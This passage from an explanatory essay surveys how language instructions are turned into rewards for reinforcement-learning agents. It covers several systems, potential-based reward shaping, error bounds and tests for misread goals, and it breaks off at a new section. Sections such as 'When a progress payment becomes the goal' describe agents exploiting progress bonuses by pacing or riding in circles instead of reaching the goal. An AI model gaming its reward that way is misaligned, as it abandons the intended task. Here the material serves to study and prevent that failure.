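Φ(s) = α·sim(f_I(s), f_T(g)) − (1 − α)·sim(f_I(s), f_I(s₀))

Here sim is the similarity between two lists, s₀ is the starting situation, and α is 0.7. The first term rewards resemblance to the goal, and the second penalises resemblance to the start.

The second term can have a large effect. Suppose similarity to the goal rises from 0.25 to 0.27, while similarity to the first image falls from 1 to 0.9. Φ then rises by 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.044, and 0.03 of that comes just from the scene looking different. An agent that walked to the blue key could also earn that 0.03.

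The researchers tested Φ on images from six successful simulated runs, taking four from each run, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. Φ should have risen at all 18 steps from one image to the next, and it rose at 13. The best alternatives, in which a vision-language model first described the image in words, rose at 12. Φ had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 5 milliseconds per image compared with 2 seconds for the alternatives.

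Φ was also higher at the end than at the start in all six runs, but this is weak evidence that it had captured the goal. The penalty is for similarity to the first image, so it is always largest at the start, and any visible change reduces it. All the images came from successful runs, so the test couldn't show whether Φ also rises when a robot does the wrong thing.

Small objects were a particular problem. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg that was about seven pixels long in CLIP's input image. CLIP processes an image in square patches, and the whole peg fitted inside one patch, which left little information about how far the peg had been inserted.

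The wording of the goal also mattered, at least for the systems that described images in words. When the goal was "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", their descriptions repeated the goal's language before the robot had done anything, which inflated the score. The researchers therefore worded the goal as a description of the finished state, "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

Training used a more complicated formula:

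R = r_base + β·σ(Φ)·(1 + ΔΦ)

The base reward r_base is Φ or its latest change, and β sets the size of a bonus. The term σ(Φ) rises from near 0 to near 1 as Φ passes a threshold, and ΔΦ is the latest increase in Φ. Although the researchers call Φ a potential, this isn't potential-based shaping, which would add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. The bonus continues for as long as Φ stays high, so it can change which policy is best.

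Agents trained with Reward-Zero learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with a hand-written reward alone. But the Reward-Zero agents received the language score in addition to that reward, so the result supports using a sentence as a supplement and doesn't show that a sentence can replace the hand-written reward.

The score alone can't separate a misread goal from an error in measuring progress. The peg and the five missed steps suggest that measuring progress is the weaker part, as does the noise that other researchers have found in image-based rewards. Finding out how often the score reflects a misread goal would require a test with runs toward the wrong object.

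### Comparing situations

A vision-language model can also look at two images and pick the one closer to the goal. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses these choices to find a target image for the agent to reach. After some of the agent's episodes, it takes five images and asks the model Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each is closer to the goal than the best image so far. Any image the model judges closer joins a list of at most ten candidates.

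The model then compares pairs of candidates, and the results update a rating for each image. The ratings follow the Elo system for chess players:

E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

e_i ← e_i + T·(S_i − E_i)

Here e_i and e_j are the current ratings of images i and j, E_i is the result they predict for image i, and S_i is the actual result. The constant C controls how much a difference in ratings affects the prediction, and T controls how fast ratings change. An image's rating rises more when it beats a higher-rated image than when it beats a lower-rated one. A single wrong choice has a limited effect, and later comparisons can reverse it.

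Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the agent's target. A separate network, which learns from the agent's own images, reduces each image to 16 numbers. The reward is the negative of the distance between the current image's numbers and the target's. When the target changes, the method recalculates the rewards for past experience.

In the corridor, the first target might show the agent in cell 7, and later ones might show it in cell 9 and then at the red key. An image can become the target only after the agent has been in the place it shows, so the method depends on each target leading the agent to something better. A person can also look at the current target to see which key it shows, which they can't do with CLIP's list of numbers for a sentence.

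Across two classic control tasks and five robot manipulation tasks, GoalLadder reached an average success rate of about 95% from an instruction alone. The next-best method, RL-VLM-F, reached about 45%. It also has a vision-language model compare images, but it trains a reward model on the answers. VLM-RM and a video-based method called RoboCLIP performed poorly on most of the tasks. On one task, GoalLadder outperformed an agent trained on the true reward.

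The gap between 95% and 45% depends partly on the number of queries allowed. Zakharov and Whiteson ran RL-VLM-F at GoalLadder's query rate and attribute some of its difficulty to needing more feedback. The comparison shows that GoalLadder makes better use of a small number of queries, and allowing more might narrow the gap. Each result comes from only three training runs.

The method can tolerate occasional mistakes in the ratings, but not consistent ones. If the vision-language model always mistook red for blue, the blue key would keep winning comparisons and become the target. The experiments hardly tested this, because their instructions were as plain as "open the drawer". For such instructions, the distance is probably more likely to fail than the ratings, because two images can look almost the same even if the gripper has caught the handle in only one of them. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge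 that visual similarity can be a poor guide to progress. Their method also assumes that a single image can show success, which rules out goals such as walking in a circle.

### Predicting progress from video

Instead of relying on a general-purpose model, researchers can train one specifically to estimate progress. The model in *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes the video so far and an instruction, and it outputs a number for progress between 0 and 1. Its training minimises this loss:

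L = Σ_t (R(o_{1:t}, z) − t/T)² + Σ_t R(o′_{1:t}, z)²

R is the model's output, z is the instruction, and o_{1:t} is the first t frames of a successful demonstration with T frames. In the second sum, o′ is a video unrelated to the instruction. The first sum pushes the output toward the fraction of the demonstration shown so far, and the second pushes it toward zero for the unrelated video.

For example, a five-frame video of a walk to the red key should score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with the instruction "Fetch the red key", but 0 throughout with "Fetch the blue key". One sum in the loss penalises errors in estimating progress, and the other penalises credit for the wrong goal. However, the mismatched videos are unrelated to the instruction, so training probably does more to help the model distinguish a drawer from a cup than a red key from a blue one. The target t/T also assumes equal progress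 in every frame, even if the robot in the demonstration paused.

Demonstrations show only success, but a robot in training mostly fails. The researchers imitated failure by playing part of a video backwards. If the video runs forward until the robot grasps a cup and then reverses, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the target falls with each reversed frame. To test the effect, they had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Its agreement with the true ranking was 0.82 (1 is perfect) when the training data included reversed videos and 0.56 when it didn't.

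The model could also have predicted progress by counting frames, since later frames in a demonstration always have higher targets. To prevent this, the researchers marked only the first frame's position. When they marked every frame, the output followed successful demonstrations more closely, but the ranking score for real attempts fell to 0.71. A progress model can therefore perform better on successful videos but worse at its task in training.

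In simulation, the researchers trained the model on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and a large public collection of robot videos. A robot then practised eight new tasks using the model's output as its reward, and reached a success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best rival. When the robot received only a bonus for success, its success rate stayed near zero, so the progress estimates contributed to the result. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. A rival reward model raised it from 8% to 10%.

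In those real-world runs, information about the goal came from both the instruction and a human supervisor, who signalled success. That signal earned the robot a bonus and ended the attempt. If the model had misread the instruction, the robot could have received progress rewards for the wrong behaviour, but the supervisor would have withheld the bonus.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a robot that successfully picked up a sponge, passed it from one hand to the other and scrubbed a plate, while the model's scores tracked its progress poorly. They suspect the causes were the camera angle, the partly hidden sponge and a lack of two-armed robots in the public videos. This suggests that progress estimates are more likely to fail in unfamiliar scenes, at least when the instruction is clear. The reward also failed to help robots that started by confidently doing the wrong task, partly because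 they took so long to unlearn it.

### Planning toward an internal goal

Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. Such a model usually represents a situation as a list of numbers called a *latent state*. An agent can plan by predicting the results of several sequences of actions and choosing the one whose predicted states come closest to a goal, but the goal must also be expressed as a latent state.

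*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a system that uses one network to predict both the next state and intermediate goals, or subgoals. Given the current state and an action, the network predicts the next state. Given the current state, a sentence and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the state the agent should be in after completing that fraction of the remaining task. LAGO learned to predict subgoals from 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions attached.

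To plan, LAGO predicts five subgoals, with ρ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It imagines many sequences of ten actions and looks for the one with the lowest cost, which is approximately

J ≈ Σ_k λ^k · min_h distance(z_h, z_k)

where z_k is subgoal k, z_h is the predicted state after h actions, and λ can give later subgoals less weight. (The actual formula uses a smooth version of the minimum.) A plan only has to pass close to each subgoal at some point, so it can curve around an obstacle. LAGO predicts new subgoals at every planning step.

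The sentence determines the subgoals, and the distance measures how close an imagined plan comes to them. This keeps interpreting the sentence fairly separate from measuring progress. StateFactory, the system behind Shen and colleagues' distance formula, does the same. The separation isn't complete, because an error in a subgoal could mean that LAGO misinterpreted the goal or that it chose a poor way to reach it.

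The main test was Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water ends the run. With the goal ten steps away, LAGO succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated the same demonstrations without planning. The imitation policy did better on the two hardest settings of a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, succeeding in 45% and 40% of attempts, compared with 29% and 11% for LAGO.

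Barbeau and colleagues also gave the planner perfect subgoals, calculated from the shortest path. This made no real difference on the cube task, so subgoal quality wasn't limiting LAGO there. The researchers suspect that the model is poor at predicting what happens when the arm grasps something. In Kingdom, perfect subgoals helped once the goal was ten or more steps away, and they conclude that subgoal quality is the main bottleneck over long distances. But at 18 steps, the planner succeeded only 39% of the time even with perfect subgoals, so much of the failure there must come from the predictions or the search.

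LAGO also did better than planners that scored images against the sentence. One of these used LIV, a vision-language model for robotics, further trained on the same demonstrations. This planner trailed LAGO by 44 percentage points in Kingdom and by 7 in a manipulation task, even though it could use the simulator to find out exactly what each action would do, while LAGO had to predict the results. Without the extra training, LIV succeeded in about 9% and 13% of attempts on the two tasks. This is further evidence that image scores work poorly for planning unless the scoring model has seen similar scenes.

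Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, work in the opposite direction. Their system, Somniloquy, translates the agent's imagined states into a sentence and checks whether that sentence entails the goal, meaning that the goal must be true if the sentence is. The reward is

R(s_t) = 1 if the translation of s₀ … s_t entails the goal and the translation of s₀ … s_{t−1} does not, and 0 otherwise

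The second condition ensures the reward goes to the step that reaches the goal. A simpler version translates the whole imagined plan and rewards its last state, so it also credits whatever the agent did after reaching the goal.

Somniloquy tests for entailment by checking whether the translation contains the goal sentence word for word. The translator learned from a rule-based narrator that had access to the simulator's true state, and the researchers could choose the narrator's wording to suit the test. A request for "the crimson key" would fail if the narrator always wrote "red".

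The researchers tried four goals in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks: going to a red key, a blue ball, a green ball and a purple box. The world model learned from 50,000 random steps without any reward, and the agent then practised entirely inside this model. The translation reward matched a reward model trained on true labels of when the agent had reached each goal. All the agents, including those with the simpler version, reached 100% success in the real environment after 100 policy updates. The tasks were therefore too easy for final success to separate the methods, and the simpler version did worse only in the training curves.

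Somniloquy has no graded progress estimate that could be wrong, so interpretation is more likely to fail. It also gives the agent no guidance until an imagined plan reaches the goal, which was manageable in a small room but could be a serious problem in a long task. Mistakes in the world model can have the same effect as mistakes in translation. An agent could be rewarded for an imagined visit to the red key when the same actions would take it somewhere else in the real room. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their evaluation of the translations can't distinguish these two sources of error.

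## What a misread goal costs and what misjudged progress costs

In the corridor, an agent that walks straight from cell 5 to the red key arrives on its fifth step and earns an intended return of 0.9^4 = 0.656. An agent that takes the request to mean the blue key walks just as directly to cell 0 and earns nothing. If an agent has the right goal but a faulty progress estimate, and steps left once before turning round, it reaches the red key on its seventh step. Its return is then 0.9^6 = 0.531, which is 19% less than if it had walked straight there.

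One misreading therefore lowers the return about five times as much as one such detour, but the total loss also depends on how often each happens. An agent that misreads the goal with probability p and otherwise walks straight to the key has an expected return of 0.656 × (1 − p). When p is 0.19, this is 0.531, the same return as an agent that never misreads the goal but wastes two steps on every run. If the agent wasted two steps every time and misread only one request in twenty, the detours would lower its average return more than the misreadings would.

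| Wasted steps | Return lost at γ = 0.9 | Return lost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Each percentage in the table is also the share of runs on which the agent would have to misread the goal to lose the same amount of reward on average. At γ = 0.99, delay loses little reward, but a misread goal still loses all of it. The case for worrying about misreadings first is therefore stronger when γ is high, and also when the wrong outcome does harm. If reaching the blue key had an intended reward of −1 instead of 0, misreading the goal on 9.5% of runs would be as bad as taking the two-step detour on all of them.

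This arithmetic assumes that a progress error costs nothing except steps. For one kind of progress reward, that assumption is a theorem.

### Why a wrong progress estimate can be harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, such as a progress estimate. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

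F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the *potential*, and this is the potential-based form of shaping. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every later state except the last. After N steps, the sum is

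γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the cancellation happens on every possible run and therefore in the average.

The same holds for individual actions. In his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) writes Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in s, so the agent has no reason to switch actions. Near-optimal policies also keep their rank.

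Suppose the designer writes the correct reward for the red key but gets the progress estimate backwards, with Φ = (10 − c)/10 in cells c = 1 to 9 and Φ = 0 at both keys. From cell 5, the extra reward is 0.04 for a step left and −0.14 for a step right, so it favors the wrong direction. But the final step onto the blue key has an extra reward of −0.9. The discounted extra rewards on the walk to either key sum to exactly −0.5, so the total is 0.156 for the red key and −0.5 for the blue key, still a difference of 0.656.

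A good Φ makes the problem much easier. If Φ is the best achievable return from each cell, every step towards the red key gives a total reward of exactly 0, including the ordinary reward. A step left from cell 5 gives −0.125, the return lost by wasting two steps. The reward then shows immediately whether a step was good, before the agent finds the key.

So the quality of Φ affects how fast the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 2003 result that makes this precise for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Shaping with Φ has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting every entry for state s at Φ(s). A wrong Φ is therefore a wrong initial estimate, which the agent corrects with experience. The equivalence holds only if the agent chooses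 actions by comparing the entries for a state, and it doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards that isn't potential-based, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The potential Φ can change during training, as a learned progress estimate usually does, provided that each step uses the old version for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it enters. Rewriting an arbitrary bonus as a potential is riskier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method was claimed to do this for any Markov reward, but that later work showed the conversion can change the optimal policy.

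Adding F to a reward preserves that reward's optimal policies, even if the reward specifies the wrong goal. If the designer wants the red key but the reward is for the blue key, a perfect Φ for the red key won't correct the mistake. A Φ built from a misread sentence does no lasting harm as long as the reward itself is for the red key.

### The condition on terminal states

When an episode ends, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains in the return. If the agent can end the episode in states with different values of Φ, it can gain reward by choosing where to stop.

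*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0. The second is the right choice, but with a discount factor of γ, shaping makes it worth 100 + 10γ and the first worth 1,000γ. The first is therefore worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

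The same failure can happen in the corridor. If the designer doubles the backwards potential, so that it is 1 in cell 5, and lets it keep rising to 2 at the blue key instead of dropping to 0, the walk to the red key is worth 0.656 − 1 = −0.344 and the walk to the blue key is worth 0.9^5 × 2 − 1 = 0.181. The best policy is then to fetch the blue key, which is the wrong one, even though the designer specified the right goal.

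The remedy is to set Φ to zero in any state where an episode ends. This includes a state where a time limit cuts the episode off, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last step instead, but explains that this fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier, in the states next to the terminal ones.

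*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the potential is zero at the end of an episode and only reaching the goal gives a reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return. A run that times out in cell 9, next to the red key, has the same total as one that times out in cell 1. The individual steps still have different rewards, so an algorithm that learns from each step can use them, but one that only compares whole runs learns nothing from the near miss. The paper's method keeps the potential at the end and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

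### A bound for small errors

Most of the rewards that people and language models write aren't potential-based, and a weaker guarantee covers those. Suppose the specified reward is never more than ε away from the intended reward on any step. A policy's return under one can then differ from its return under the other by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The agent picks the policy that looks best under the specified reward. In the worst case, that reward overrates the chosen policy by ε/(1 − γ) and underrates the truly best policy by the same amount. Adding the two gives

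loss of intended return ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the bound is 20ε. If every reward in the corridor is within 0.001 of the truth, the agent loses at most 0.02, or 3% of the 0.656 available. If the errors are as large as 0.01, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.2, about 30%. For errors of 0.033 or more, the bound exceeds 0.656, so it no longer rules out any loss.

A swapped goal is far beyond that point. The specified reward is 1 in cell 0, where it should be 0, and 0 in cell 10, where it should be 1. This makes ε equal to 1 and the bound equal to 20, about thirty times the most that can be lost, so the bound is useless for a misread goal, though it is useful for small inaccuracies.

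Small errors in each reward can still do as much harm as getting the goal wrong if they recur at every step. Suppose the specified reward is 0.05 too high for each step between cells 4 and 5, and 0.05 too low for each step from cell 5 to the red key. Pacing between cells 4 and 5 forever is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while walking to the key is worth 0.656 minus 0.205 in discounted penalties, or 0.451. The agent therefore paces and never fetches anything. The smallest error that can cause this from cell 5 is about 0.047, or roughly one twentieth of the key's reward.

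Large errors can also cause no loss. If the backwards potential from earlier is ten times as large, with zeros still at both keys, the last step onto the blue key carries a penalty of 9. The bound then allows a loss of 180, but the actual loss is zero. The bound depends only on the size of the errors, and their arrangement can matter more.

A similar bound applies to agents that use a progress estimate to choose actions directly, as Shen and colleagues' system does when it ranks candidate actions. Such an estimate serves as a *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a 1994 result by Singh and Yee. If the estimated value of every state is within ε of the best achievable return, and the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus estimated future value discounted by γ, its return falls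 short of the best achievable by at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

That is 18ε in the corridor and 198ε at γ = 0.99. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same general form for agents whose model of the environment is also approximate. These results are hard to apply to a score from a vision-language model, because "70% complete" isn't a return, and nobody knows how far it is from the actual return.

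### When a progress payment becomes the goal

The pacing agent's behaviour depended on a rather contrived pattern of errors, but a more natural mistake has the same effect. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 for the red key but replaces the earlier bonus for standing near it with a bonus b for each step towards it, with no penalty for stepping back. The goal is right, and the bonus correctly identifies which steps are progress.

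Consider the agent in cell 9. The step onto the key is itself a step towards it, so taking the key is worth 1 + b. The alternative is to step back to cell 8, return to cell 9, and keep doing this. The backward steps pay nothing, and the forward ones pay b on the second step, the fourth, and so on:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) = 0.9b/0.19

That is about 4.74b, which exceeds 1 + b when b is above roughly 0.27. With b = 0.3, pacing is worth 1.42 and the key is worth 1.3. The best policy from cell 5 is then to walk to cell 9 and pace next to the key forever. Its intended return is 0, the same as for a trip to the blue key. The threshold falls as γ rises, as it did with the earlier bonus, and is about 0.02 at γ = 0.99.

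The two errors begin to overlap here. The designer meant the bonus to measure progress, but the agent gets a positive bonus for each lap despite making no net progress. Above the threshold, the bonus determines what the agent pursues, so the error in measuring progress gives the agent the wrong goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) got a very similar result in a well-known early experiment, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards while it headed towards the goal and losing none on the way back.

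Klassen reduces the case to a line of states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding 3 for each step forward makes a step forward worth 2 and leaves a step back worth −1. A forward-and-back loop then earns 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat it until the total exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. Klassen fixes this by giving the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so the loop totals −2.

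Ng and colleagues attributed several known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that weren't potential-based. In the corridor, the potential-based version of the bonus would use the potential Φ = b × c in cells 1 to 9 and zero at the keys. A step from cell 8 to cell 9 then gives a shaping reward of 0.1b, and the step back gives −1.8b. As Bahrpeyma notes, some steps in a loop can still have positive shaping rewards. However, the cancellation means that a policy can't increase its return by going round the loop.

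The potential-based form is easy to use in a corridor and harder to use with a learned progress model. A distance in cells is the same each time the agent stands in the same place, so a program can subtract each distance from the next. If a model's score depends on the video so far, the same place may have a different score on the second visit. The designer can still use the potential-based form, but the state then has to include whatever part of the history the score depends on.

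### When training runs out first

Even a correct reward with a safe potential can fail, because the theorem covers which policy is best, not whether the agent will find it. An agent rewarded only for success must first reach the goal by chance, and a bad progress signal makes that less likely.

An agent in the corridor that steps left or right at random finds the red key before the blue one in half of its episodes. Suppose a backwards progress signal makes it step left 80% of the time instead. Left steps are then four times as common as right steps, the red key is five cells away, and the chance of reaching it first is

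1/(1 + 4⁵) = 1/1,025

If the agent gets 100 episodes and keeps the same bias throughout, there is a 91% chance that it never sees the red key. With ten cells on each side instead of five, only about one episode in a million would succeed. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a real learner would gradually lose the bias after repeated disappointing visits to the blue key. But the problem does grow with distance, and there are far more ways to miss the goal in a robot's environment than in a corridor.

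Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested how much bad progress estimates matter when the true reward is also available. Their tasks included pressing a button and opening a window with a simulated robot arm, and opening a microwave in a simulated kitchen. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. When the agent had only this reward, many runs never reached the goal by chance and scored zero throughout training, even though the reward specified the right goal. Runs that did reach it soon learned the best policy.

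The researchers trained a network on a small vision-language model's choices between pairs of images, much as RL-VLM-F does. They used the network's score as a potential to guide the agent and compared this with RL-VLM-F, whose score they added directly to the true reward. Both approaches helped by similar amounts on opening the window and the microwave. On pressing the button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, RL-VLM-F hindered learning a good policy, and the researchers found that labelling mistakes could make it settle on a worse one. On all five tasks, the agent learned faster with the potential-based version than with the true reward alone.

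On the button task, only 59.4% of the labels agreed with the true order of the images, yet the potential still led to the best policy sooner than a hand-written progress reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the object. The hand-written reward wasn't potential-based, which may explain why it could lead to a worse policy. On the door-opening and drawer-opening tasks, the labels were about as accurate as always choosing the first image, and the potential helped only slightly but did no harm.

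The most informative test replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the right answer at a fixed rate. At zero accuracy, the program always labeled the image *further* from the goal as the better one, which is close to misreading the goal. The agent still learned to open the door. It tended to start more slowly than agents with no shaping, but over the 20 runs it eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even a wrong signal may have led it to explore more efficiently. This was one task in one simulator, and the corridor calculation gives a reason to doubt that a backwards signal would usually be so harmless.

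The size of the potential also matters in practice, even though the theorem allows any size. Müller and Kudenko kept theirs below 0.9, with a goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal would always give a positive reward. If the potential in the corridor were equal to the cell number, it would correctly guide the agent towards the red key, but the step from cell 9 onto the key would give a reward of 1 − 9 = −8. Fetching the key would still be the optimal policy, but the agent would receive a large penalty the first time it reached the key, and it might take many episodes to learn that staying away is no better.

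An agent that never found the red key and an agent that went for the blue one have the same intended return, so nobody could use that number to tell them apart. More training can help the first agent but will only make the second more reliable at fetching the wrong key.

### How a small error can produce a wrong goal

So far, misreading a goal has meant mistaking one key for the other. Many systems infer a reward from what people do or write, as inverse reward design does, and their errors about the goal can be small or large. These systems need a model of how a person with a given goal behaves, and no such model is exact. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small error in this model can distort the inferred reward.

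Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result, which holds for any environment with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions, and any margin of error, however small. There is always a possible person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model, in every state and for every reward the person might have, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible squared distance. Unlucky data can't explain this, because every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

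They illustrate the result with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes the person's taste, with θ near 0 for low numbers and θ near 1 for high ones. The model assumes that people usually pick numbers they like. The actual person behaves almost exactly like that, but if θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from one extremely narrow band.

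If that band is around 0.9, a learner that sees the person pick 0.9 infers that the person prefers high numbers, when the pick is actually strong evidence that they prefer low ones. The band can be so narrow that the person and the model hardly differ overall.

Nobody is likely to have that quirk at exactly the actions somebody recorded, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second result excludes it with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, doesn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The technical condition also requires a minimum curvature c, and it leads to a linear bound:

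expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's choices are from the person's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the bound, so a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error, although a small c can make the bound too loose to be useful. The assumption can fail even in ordinary settings, such as a simple navigation problem the researchers describe. They also assume throughout that the data determine a single best reward, but real demonstrations often don't.

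The experiments were more encouraging than the first theorem. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too much about nearby rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was, and the researchers built one simulated player by imitating 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. In every case, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers didn't look for the worst case, so the experiments support the view that it is rare but don't show how rare.

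The linear bound also applies to the reward's parameters, and the agent's return can be much more sensitive than they are. Hong and colleagues say they chose to bound the parameters partly because some environments amplify small disagreements between two rewards, which makes it impossible to bound performance without knowing the environment. If the learner in the corridor infers that the red key is in cell 9 instead of cell 10, the parameter is off by only one cell out of eleven, but an agent that walks to cell 9 and waits there has an intended return of zero.

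## Checking that the goal was read correctly

To find out whether a sentence was misread, the designer has to look at the goal the interpreter produced, if the system writes one down, or at what the agent does. Rereading the sentence won't show this. Recent work on robots and simulated assistants contains examples of at least five kinds of mistake to look for.

The agent can pick the wrong object. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle game in which a player asks an assistant for a red key. The board has three red keys, and the player's route makes sense for only one of them.

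The goal can have a *missing condition*. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) uses the instruction "wash dishes with dishwasher". The full goal is a closed, running dishwasher that contains the plate, the cup and the soap. A goal that omits the soap is still well formed, and a planner would carry it out without reporting an error.

Some requests depend on an *unstated constraint*. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), people asked a robot to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. One correction, which few people would think to give in advance, told the robot to keep lowering the box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while the box was high enough to fall.

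An instruction can also have the *wrong scope*. In another of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person wants three of each, but the request could also mean one of each or all the forks and knives in the drawer.

Finally, the interpreter can *mistake an intermediate state for the final one*. GPT-4o was given a task called "Drink" in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan household tasks. Its version of the final goal included an open freezer as well as water in a glass. A robot that closed the freezer before finishing would not meet that goal.

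### Finding situations where the readings disagree

All five mistakes are easy to miss because the wrong goal and the right one often lead to the same behaviour. A check therefore needs situations in which they don't:

1. Write down the rival readings, including some that seem silly.
2. Look for a situation in which the intended reading and each rival would make the agent do different things.
3. Put the agent in that situation and see what it does.
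4. If more than one reading is still plausible and a mistake would be costly, ask the user.

Suppose the instruction in the corridor is "Fetch the red key", and the interpreter may have read it as any of four goals. The table shows which cell the agent would walk to under each one.

| Reading | Only a red key, in cell 10; start in cell 5 | Red in cell 10, blue in cell 0; start in cell 5 | Red in cell 0, blue in cell 10; start in cell 7 |
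|---|---|---|---|
| The red key | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The blue key | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The right-hand key | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The nearest key | 10 | Either | 10 |

The first layout reveals nothing. (The blue-key entry assumes that an agent that can't find a blue key goes for the closest match.) Bayes' rule shows why more runs wouldn't help:

P(reading | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reading) × P(reading)

With only one key present, every reading predicts a walk to cell 10 with probability 1, so the test leaves each reading exactly as probable as before, even if the agent succeeds a hundred times. The original two-key layout can rule out the blue-key reading but never the right-hand one. In the last layout, only an agent looking for the red key walks to cell 0, so a single run can rule out all three other readings.

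But "the left-hand key" and "the farthest key" would pass that test too. Putting the red key back in cell 10 and starting from cell 7 would expose them both. No finite set of tests can rule out every reading, so someone has to judge which readings are worth testing for. Tests outside the corridor can miss errors in the same way. A dishwasher that already contains soap hides the missing condition, and a table set for one hides the error about forks.

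Whether the agent should ask the user depends on how much asking reduces its return. Suppose asking takes one step and the user always answers correctly. The agent then reaches the red key on its sixth step instead of its fifth, which lowers its return by 10%, from 0.656 to 0.590. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the agent would otherwise misread the goal more than 10% of the time. The threshold would be 5% if fetching the blue key had an intended reward of −1, and 1% with the original rewards and γ = 0.99.

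This calculation leaves out the user's time and patience. Asking about a specific case can save some of both, because "If the blue key is closer, do you still want the red one?" is easier to answer than a request to explain the goal again.

### Inferring the goal from words and behaviour

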